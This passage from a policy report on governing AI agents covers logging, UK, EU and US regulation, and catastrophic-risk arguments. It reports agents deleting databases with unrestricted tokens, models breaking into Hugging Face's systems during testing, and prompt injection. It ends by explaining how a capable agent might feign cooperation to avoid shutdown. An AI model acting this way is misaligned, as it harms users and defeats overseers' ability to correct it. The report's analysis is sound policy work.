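Identifiers and logs can also do harm. If people use agents to write letters, book medical appointments and manage their money, a record of what the agents do is close to a record of their users' lives. Governments and the companies that run agents could misuse it. Chan and colleagues reply that the amount of data collected should depend on the risk, and that access should be limited to the minimum needed. A regulator could see only totals by default and have to justify a request for a named person's records. Agents can also be monitored without logs, much as a filter can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation.

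These limits would help protect users, but deleting logs early also destroys evidence. Some harms appear slowly, such as bias in an agent that hires staff for years, and the same paper says that investigating them may require records that outlast the agent. Long retention is therefore easier to justify for a hiring system than for a personal assistant.

Criminals have a reason to evade the whole system, and they can do so by running an openly available model on their own hardware, removing identifiers or having an agent imitate a person. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse unidentified agents for risky actions, or require proof that a person is involved. Companies that rent out computing power could also ask large customers about their agents. None of these measures would catch a small operation on private hardware, and agents may learn to pass tests meant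 for humans or use stolen documents.

Evasion has disadvantages for the criminal, though. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign used Claude Code, so Anthropic could see its activity. An attacker who avoids this by moving to a private model may have to accept a weaker one. Identifiers would probably help more with mistakes by law-abiding businesses, such as the furniture shop, than with determined attackers. That is still useful, because such a business can usually be located and is usually insured.

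The same requirements could strengthen companies that are already powerful. If banks and shops admit only agents from certified companies, users will have little choice but to use those companies, even if their logging is intrusive or their agents work badly in the user's language. Most of the products in the index already rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free tools, citing Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. A free certificate would keep small developers in the market, but if anyone could get one automatically, it might show who runs an agent but not whether the agent is safe.

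Regulators could also require identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens. Or they could let people run unidentified agents, but count the missing identifier against them when deciding liability if an agent hurts someone. This last option restricts users least, but it deters only people whom a court can find.

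## What laws and regulators require of agents so far

People who say agents have outpaced governance may mean that existing law doesn't apply to agents, that officials have published no guidance, that nobody has made binding rules for agents, or that regulators don't enforce the rules they have. In December 2026, general law applied to consumer agents, and several governments had published guidance. But most binding rules specifically for agents were still proposals, and regulators had announced little enforcement.

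Some regulators have heard the same complaint. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. Its *Call for Views* on agents closed on 6 November 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum's first takeaway from the replies and meetings with industry was that "speed is outpacing assurance". The forum suggested that developers could release capabilities gradually so that people could monitor them in real time.

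### General law that already applies

The UK government has so far relied on existing regulators rather than a general AI law. Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* cited a Financial Times report that an AI bill was unlikely in the legislative programme due in May. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, two cabinet ministers, Kendall and Kyle, asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI and report on their progress every year.

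On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Their main point is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Suppose a personal agent reads a user's email, notices that a car insurance policy is about to expire, and offers to arrange a new one on credit. UK consumer law requires the agent's provider to describe it accurately and use fair terms. The inbox contains personal data about everyone who has written to the user, so the provider needs a lawful basis for processing it, as Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains. Arranging the credit may count as credit broking,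 which can require FCA authorisation. If the agent collects offers from several websites, it could also count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, according to the law firm Ashurst. The provider would then have to assess the risk that users encounter fraud and other illegal content.

In UK finance, a company's duties depend on what its agent does. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that payment services, financial promotions and financial advice may require authorisation, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. But a tool that gives general information without a personal recommendation currently falls outside financial regulation. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that this boundary may eventually have to move, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He regarded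 that as a decision for Parliament and did not ask for new powers over AI.

In the United States, the most direct test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity over Comet, a browser agent that shopped on Amazon without identifying itself. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction around August 2026. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held that the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems.

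The court based this ruling on one statute and the record before it, so the ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. It also raises a difficulty for other cases, because the statute covers intentional access. If an agent enters a system that its user never meant it to enter, and the user counts as the one accessing it, no one may have had the necessary intent. General law would then apply to the conduct without making anyone liable for it.

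### How UK regulators responded to Muse

Meta's Muse is a personal agent that can renew car insurance, chase refunds and make purchases online. Meta released it in the United States in September 2026, and it passed 10 million downloads within about three months, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Meta launched it in the UK on 24 November.

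Eight days before that launch, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to the Chancellor and other ministers. The regulators wrote that they expected companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against the same requirements. They complained that companies' engagement had not been "consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

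The CMA, the ICO and the FCA published statements on the day Muse launched. According to the CMA (2026), Meta had told it about the planned launch several weeks earlier and then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders can't tell how much the intervention achieved. The CMA is still reviewing how Meta presents Muse and how the agent works in practice.

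The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) announced that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO had also told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. This matters for people who never chose to use Muse but appear in a user's contacts or messages. Meta could presumably leave the voluntary scheme, but it would still have to obey data protection law.

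The FCA's statement named no companies. But in the UK, Muse cannot see users' bank balances, investments or mortgages, though it can in the United States. According to Cyprus Mail, Meta hopes to add links to British banks after it has consulted regulators and obtained any licences the law requires. This is good evidence that general law can limit what an agent does before anyone is harmed, even without rules written for agents. Meta may have had other reasons to wait, such as the work of connecting to British banks.

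A check at launch can quickly go out of date, though. An agent that explains a household's spending might start recommending loans after an update. Legal 500 advises businesses that integrate someone else's agent to list in their contracts which changes need fresh approval, such as access to a new kind of data or the removal of a confirmation step. Otherwise, the supplier may be able to make a change that creates new legal duties for its customer.

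The regulators' statements also concentrate on commerce. Loosemore says he knows of no senior government figure who has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Remedies for a bad purchase would do little for someone whose agent missed a deadline for a disability benefit.

### Guidance

UK regulators began publishing guidance on agents well before Muse became a product. Mondaq reports that by 10 March 2026 the CMA had released advice on complying with consumer law when using AI agents. The advice shows businesses how a regulator with enforcement powers interprets existing law, but it does not create new law.

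Data protection guidance is taking longer. Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects to publish it in spring 2027. He acknowledges that agents raise "novel questions" about how the law applies. For example, an agent's access to data may change while it works, which makes it harder to keep the data secure and to tell people in advance what they are agreeing to. A company launching an agent in December 2026 therefore had to comply with the law before this guidance was available.

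The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, released on 31 March, discusses risks and possible safeguards, but it is not guidance in this sense. According to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, the paper warns readers not to treat it as an indication of any regulator's policy.

In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies issued their first joint guidance on securing agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* summarises the main advice: give agents only the access they need, introduce them in phases, monitor them closely and require a person to approve high-risk actions. The advice on access addresses the fault behind the PocketOS deletion in April, when an agent found a token with unrestricted permissions. A company can ignore this guidance without breaking a law, but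 a court might ask why it did when deciding whether it was negligent.

Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data from the start, assign responsibility to named people, and decide which steps need human approval. It also asks them to give users the information and training to use agents responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's existing laws apply to organisations that use agents.

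The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Its work includes agent security and ways to identify agents and control what they may do. Technical standards could answer some questions that general law leaves open, such as how a bank can check that an agent has a customer's permission to make a payment. But NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

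### Binding rules and the dates they start

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers agents, though not as a separate category. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and to produce outputs that influence physical or virtual surroundings. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. The Act's requirements depend mainly on how people use the system.

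An agent that a company uses to book staff travel probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the same agent probably is if the company uses it to rank job applicants, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it could delete a customer database, so these rules would not normally cover accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS.

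Most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and delayed them, the National Law Review reported. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include the models inside most agents, have applied since August 2025.

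#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission has also proposed a rule written specifically for software that makes contracts for consumers. It is Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission presented on 11 November 2026. William Fry explains how it would work. When consumers first use such a system, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
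- It asks only about some contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- It makes contracts without asking.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. A consumer might let an agent reorder washing powder whenever it costs less than €15 but require it to ask about everything else. If the agent's provider earned a commission from the supermarket, however, the agent would have to disclose that and ask about the washing powder too. This would apply even if a consumer had chosen no confirmations. An agent funded by subscriptions could still buy without asking if the consumer's settings allowed it. William Fry compares the commission rule to a human agent's duty of loyalty.

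On one reading, the rule could stop a retailer's own assistant from ever buying from the retailer's catalogue without asking, because the retailer has an interest in selling its products.

The proposed confirmations may also protect people less than intended. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected the dangerous command in their permission prompt. A price and a product name are easier to judge than a shell command, but people who see dozens of confirmations may still stop reading them.

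The proposal leaves some important matters open. It bans interfaces that deceive consumers but doesn't address merchants who hide instructions to agents on product pages, a form of prompt injection. It doesn't require shops to admit agents. Financial services fall outside Article 26. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and buys the wrong thing, the law of each of the 27 member states would determine who bears the loss.

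The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force. If negotiations took two years, for example, Article 26 would apply from about the end of 2029.

#### US state laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws are relevant to agents because agents run on such models. But they mostly don't cover the businesses that deploy agents, and California's law would not normally require developers to report an incident such as a deleted customer database.

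The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it depends on the companies' willingness to continue, as do the pauses that some developers have announced after incidents.

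### Enforcement

UK regulators have strong powers over companies that break existing law. The FCA can fine a firm, censure it publicly, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. But the regulators announced no penalties in their 24 November statements, and no findings that a company had broken the law. So far, their visible influence on consumer agents has come mostly from talking to companies.

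That can still change what companies do. Ten large AI developers made or promised data protection changes after scrutiny from the ICO, including clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. These changes concerned the underlying models more than what agents do with them. The regulator also admitted that current ways of training these models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it has raised this with the government.

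In the autumn the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some of these, agents had reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. An enquiry could lead to formal action, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

Enforcement also depends on regulators finding out what went wrong. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. That would help regulators learn about failures of agents in banks, but not about an agent that deletes a software company's files. The four UK regulators have also set up an online form where consumers can describe their experience with Muse and other agents. Consumers can report only the problems they notice, so the form may reveal unwanted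 purchases more often than hidden data leaks.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would create new, stronger enforcement powers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in widespread cross-border cases, and courts and authorities could order companies to disclose evidence of how an online practice works. An accompanying proposal would require traders based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it.

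### How long the response to Muse took

The table shows how long regulators took to respond after the release of one product, Muse. This report has only the month of Muse's US release, September, so the table gives a range for each interval that starts then.

| Event | Date | Time from US release | Time from UK launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance on agents available | By 10 March 2026 | At least 175 days before | At least 259 days before |
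| Joint statement by four regulators | 30 October 2026 | 30 to 59 days after | 25 days before |
| Joint letter to ministers | 16 November 2026 | 47 to 76 days after | 8 days before |
| CMA, ICO and FCA statements | 24 November 2026 | 55 to 84 days after | Same day |
| ICO guidance on agents due | Spring 2027 | About 5 to 9 months after | About 3 to 6 months after |

In the UK, consumer and data protection law covered Muse from its first day on the market. Regulators commented publicly on the launch the same day, or 55 to 84 days after the US release. But a binding rule written for agents could take years. If Article 26 applied from the end of 2029, it would come more than three years after Muse's US release and would apply in the EU rather than the UK.

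One could therefore cite the same product as evidence that regulators were ready or that they are years behind, depending on what counts as a response. The length of the delay also depends on whether it is measured from the US or the UK release. The US date is better for judging how quickly regulators anywhere react to a new product, and the UK date for judging how long British users went without a response.

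Muse is also an unusually favourable case for regulators. Meta is a large company with a lot to lose from a dispute, and it told the CMA about its plans weeks in advance. OpenClaw spread as a free program from an individual developer, and people could install it without waiting for a national launch, so regulators had no launch date to prepare for and no large company to negotiate with.

The Comet case took longer. Comet was already on the market at the end of 2025, at least seven months before the Ninth Circuit ruled on Amazon's injunction. That ruling removed a restriction instead of adding one, which shows another problem with measuring lag. A slow response may be worse than a quick one, but a quick response may also be wrong or have no effect.

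To establish a general lag, researchers would have to choose a set of agents in advance, such as the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, and define a regulatory response the same way for all of them. They would also have to include the products that have received no response. Studying only the agents that regulators had already acted on would leave out the longest delays and make regulators look faster than they are.

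### Is general law enough?

Some people think general law already covers most of what agents do, and that writing special rules now would be a mistake. The case of Muse is evidence for this view, since existing financial rules appear to have kept it away from British bank accounts. A payments law can also outlast changes in technology, because it applies whether a person, a script or an AI agent makes the payment.

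Special rules for agents could lock in today's ideas about how to make them safe. The CISA guidance of May 2026 recommends human approval for high-risk actions. If a legislature had made approval of each command the only acceptable safeguard, Anthropic could not have replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automatic filter three months later. In Anthropic's experiment, that filter stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and a law could require both safeguards. But the experiment shows how a rule that seems cautious could force companies to use a weaker control.

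Rules can also be too broad. Mondaq reports that many large companies now ban their suppliers from using agents at all, even for work such as scheduling that never involves the buyer's data. A law that broad would prevent harmless uses in every company.

In Russia, an e-commerce association asked the government on 1 December to define agents' powers and assign responsibility for their decisions. Inc. Russia reports that Fyodor Virin of the research company Data Insight thinks it is too early to develop specific limits because the market for shopping agents has not yet taken shape. The CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warns that interventions that undermine mainstream AI services may push people towards alternatives with fewer safeguards. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the existence of OpenClaw makes the warning plausible.

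Customers may also put pressure on providers, even without regulation, by abandoning bad agents. Lewis Silkin reports that the DRCF cited a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. In another survey, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. This pressure works best on mistakes that users can see. A user may never learn that an agent chose a worse product because its provider earned a commission, and people harmed by someone else's agent can't respond by switching to another.

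The main reply is that general law often works after the damage, when someone must find the responsible party and that party must be able to pay. Both conditions are easy to meet with Meta but much harder with the anonymous author of a malicious skill, because agents are hard to trace in practice.

A party that can't pay for the harm it causes also has less reason to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a small company has $1 million in assets, and each year its agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from liability is only $1,000 a year. A safeguard that cost $50,000 a year and halved the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the company just $500. If the company considered only its own money, it wouldn't buy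 the safeguard, however clearly the law made it liable.

Legislatures could require insurance or a financial guarantee for agents that could do great damage. This wouldn't force developers to use a particular design, so it avoids much of the objection to early rules. An insurer could require approval prompts, automatic filters or tighter permissions, and change these terms as the evidence improved. But insurers may struggle to set a price when so few losses are on record, and volunteers who publish free software may be unable to afford cover. Legislatures could instead place the duty on businesses that deploy agents, but it would then not cover harm caused by people running free agents at home.

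## The case that agents are a governance problem whatever the date of AGI

People who want rules for agents now, such as compulsory insurance or limits on permissions, can argue for them without predicting when AGI will arrive. Their argument has four premises:

- An agent can do serious harm if it has access to something valuable and the authority to act on it, even if it is nowhere near generally intelligent.
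- People are giving agents more access and more authority.
- Failures that are small one at a time can add up or spread.
- Arrangements that people make early are hard to undo later.

If all this is true, waiting looks like a mistake whether AGI arrives in two years, in thirty years or never. But the conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that acting now would prevent more harm than it causes. People who broadly accept the other premises still disagree about that one.

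### Harm without general intelligence

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token with unlimited rights, and the cloud provider accepted its command, so the agent did not have to outwit anyone.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argued before such products were common that researchers should anticipate this kind of harm. They identified four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

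- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

None of these is a measure of general intelligence. A system that controls a data centre's cooling could have all four and be unable to do anything else.

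Underspecification also explains how agents differ from older software. Faulty scripts have always been able to delete databases, but a script uses only the credentials its author gave it. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had meant it to use. When people don't specify how an agent should do a task, they also don't specify which of the available permissions it should use.

Capability still matters, though. People give an agent access mainly because it seems competent, so better agents tend to get more. Capability also limits the harm an agent can do, because one that can delete customer records may be unable to bring down a power grid even with the passwords. The premise therefore holds for many harms, including deletions, leaks and mistaken payments, but not for all.

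Malcolm Murray's *The Shifting Nature Of AI Risk* (2024) goes further and calls the question of when AGI will arrive "a red herring". Murray points out that AI already outperforms people at games and image recognition, but that the world is still understandable because those systems are not agents. He thinks the better question is when a large number of agents will be acting on preferences that people may not know or understand. This probably overstates the case, because if agents' capability limits how bad the worst outcome can be, it matters a great deal when they become much more capable.

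Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, wrote *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* for The Atlantic in 2024. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024), he compares agency to a set of dials that go from 0 to 11. On this view, governance does not become necessary at any particular point. In a later interview, the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Agents and Trust* (2025), he asks what agents owe to the people they talk to and to society at large. The question matters to people such as the car rental customers who lost their bookings when PocketOS's data disappeared.

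In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grade agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people rises as users give up control, so developers should not build agents at the top level.

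It isn't clear which products the proposal would rule out. Coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at the top of the scale. But the paper also describes fully autonomous agents as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which an agent inside a well-built sandbox doesn't do. Whether the proposal rules out an agent therefore depends mostly on how strong that agent's constraints are.

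### Whether access and authority will keep growing

Developers have been installing more tools that can take actions, and by default Claude Code no longer asks users to approve most of its actions. In 2023, Chan and colleagues expected something like this because more agentic systems need less paid human work, armed forces fear falling behind their rivals, and building such systems brings prestige. Few rules restricted such systems. Agency might also emerge from general improvements in AI without anyone designing for it. Chan and colleagues predicted that current limitations would be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy".

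So far that forecast has held up well for software development but less well for smaller companies, where the share scaling up their use of agents did not rise in the past year. Access can also stay limited if someone insists on it, as the UK version of Muse shows. Chan and colleagues themselves stress that handing decisions to agents is a human choice and not inevitable.

### From small failures to a catastrophe

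Minor harms, such as slightly high rents, can add up when they affect millions of people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Landlords could still stop using the algorithm, however. Small harms would become a catastrophe only if they made one another worse or made recovery harder.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the decisive version, the cause is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative version, a series of lesser disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

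Her main example is set in 2040. By then, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who trust no source of information turn on each other, and governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout does so much damage because the earlier harms have left societies without the means to recover from it.

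Parts of this scenario have small present-day counterparts, such as the poisoned OpenClaw skills that turned users' devices into botnets. But the scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate its probability. It would also take an enormous coordinated attack to trigger it, not just small failures.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a similar criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They share Kasirzadeh's concern about gradual harm but note that her account relies heavily on people such as cyberattackers. They worry more about companies and governments using AI in their own interests and causing harms such as inequality and mass surveillance. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

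Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach every country, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

### Losing influence without a collapse

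*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any collapse or hostile AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Shops sell what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

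Suppose AI takes over more and more of the work people do in companies and governments. A firm that has people check every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so competition pushes firms to drop the checks. As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what companies produce. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as happens in some states that depend on oil, and an automated police force wouldn't refuse its orders. All of this could happen even if every agent did exactly what its operator asked.

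Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, electing a government that taxes the profits and shares them out, wouldn't solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but have less and less say in decisions. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

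The comparison with oil states suggests only a tendency. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. If so, the example supports strengthening institutions before AI profits replace wages.

However, gradual disempowerment depends on AGI more than its name suggests. In its full form, it requires AI that can compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, which is close to the usual definition of AGI, though it doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a single superintelligent system. If such AI is a century away, most of the disempowerment is too. Today's agents provide evidence only of an early step, the pressure to remove human checks. That evidence is mixed, because Anthropic's filter did better than its human testers.

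Chan and colleagues describe how less advanced AI could also shift power from most people to the few who build, fund and control the systems. This could begin with current agents, since most of the widely used products rely on models from three companies.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is harder to defend in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where blackouts and wars would presumably disrupt the supply of chips and electricity, than in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, where the economy may be booming while people lose influence over it.

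### What is hard to undo

Some arrangements are easy to change because one company can act alone. Replit began separating its customers' databases within a weekend, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's default with an update. Change is harder when many parties have to act together or when the alternative no longer exists. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If accountancy firms stopped training juniors for fifteen years, a firm that wanted to go back to human staff might find few people to hire.

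Narayanan and Kapoor's history of cars suggests that societies can correct a poor start, but slowly. In the early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility, and today's standards took more than a century to develop.

Rules can also be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) recalls how the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Because early decisions are hard to undo, governments have reason to act soon, but also to prefer rules they can easily change.

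### Can insurance cover the harm?

One objection is that insurers can handle agents' failures as ordinary business losses, which is plausible for separate accidents. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million because of an agent. The insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated and it holds $20 million, claims will exceed that in fewer than one year in 500.

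Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that hits all of them at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year. But if the faulty update comes, claims total $1 billion and the insurer's $20 million covers only 2% of them. Insurers handle similar risks from floods and earthquakes by charging more, excluding some losses or sharing the risk with other insurers. That would be harder here because no one has recorded a failure of this kind that insurers could use to set a price.

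Gradual disempowerment cannot be insured against. A company that replaces its staff with agents may break no law and cause no accident, so there is no event for a policy to cover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the response would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

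### Will markets correct unreliable agents?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips soon broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it control of a factory.

Market pressure works best when the buyer can see the failure and suffers from it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds cause, and market pressure has arguably done little to make them safer. Agents can fail in both ways, since a user will notice a deleted database but may not notice that a shopping agent favours products that earn its provider a commission.

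Visible failures don't always change behaviour. PocketOS lost its database nine months after the widely reported deletion at Replit, through a different product with a similar weakness in its permissions. Chan and colleagues expected failures to be a weak barrier because of hype and heavy investment. Testing can also harm outsiders before customers can reject a product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation in July.

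Kulveit and colleagues argue that a well-functioning market could make matters worse, because companies have more reason to replace people with agents as the agents become more reliable.

### Does slow adoption leave time?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In a study they cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, partly because factories needed new layouts to benefit from it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

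Agents have progressed slowly in smaller companies, which fits this picture, although their spread among programmers fits it less well. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign, for instance, needed only access to Claude Code.

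Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow regulation a problem even if adoption never speeds up, and they want governments to gather evidence and require transparency early. They therefore disagree with the argument from access and authority less than they first appear to. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, also argues that their case does not extend to laws on the harms of current AI.

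### What to do now

The proposed remedies differ more than the diagnoses. Chan and colleagues suggest barring systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy and health care, and discuss a regulator that would approve algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Murray wants more risk assessment now, followed by planning for a world in which people can't fully understand the risks. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Toner and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful however agents develop, such as better measuring what agents can do and reviewing how existing law applies to them.

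Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means rewarding people who report security flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their defences. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such attempts would concentrate power and soon fail, because competitors catch up within months. But they admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, and that the US federal government has done little of this well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that resilience also matters for diffuse risks. But it is less obvious what a government would have to strengthen against gradual disempowerment than against a cyberattack.

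Their May essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it acts before anyone has shown harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible, or it bypasses normal democratic procedures. A law requiring businesses to limit what their agents' credentials can do would show none of these signs, because the harm has already happened, the duty falls on the business that grants the access, and a legislature would have passed it. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would be more precautionary. The premises about access and authority therefore support limits on credentials more strongly than they support a ban.

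The essay appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, who did not co-write the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, called the attack "an unprecedented event" that deserved an unprecedented response, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). His proposals included $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, and the release of details about the attack so that others in the industry could study it. Both are closer to the resilience approach of Narayanan and Kapoor than to a ban on fully autonomous agents.

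## The case that far more capable systems are the main danger

Resilience, the approach Narayanan and Kapoor favour, works when people can tell that something has gone wrong and still have the means to fix it. Most failures of deployed agents so far have met both conditions, including the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS. People who see far more capable systems as the main danger can accept this, but they worry that a system that plans better than its overseers could hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

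### Why better planning could defeat correction

An agent can't finish a task if somebody switches it off halfway, so almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to prevent that. A weak agent can do little about it. A more capable one might predict that its overseers would stop it if they understood its plan, and that they would give it more access if it behaved well. It would then have a reason to cooperate until it no longer needed to. This requires only a goal that conflicts with what people want and enough skill at planning, not consciousness or hatred of people.

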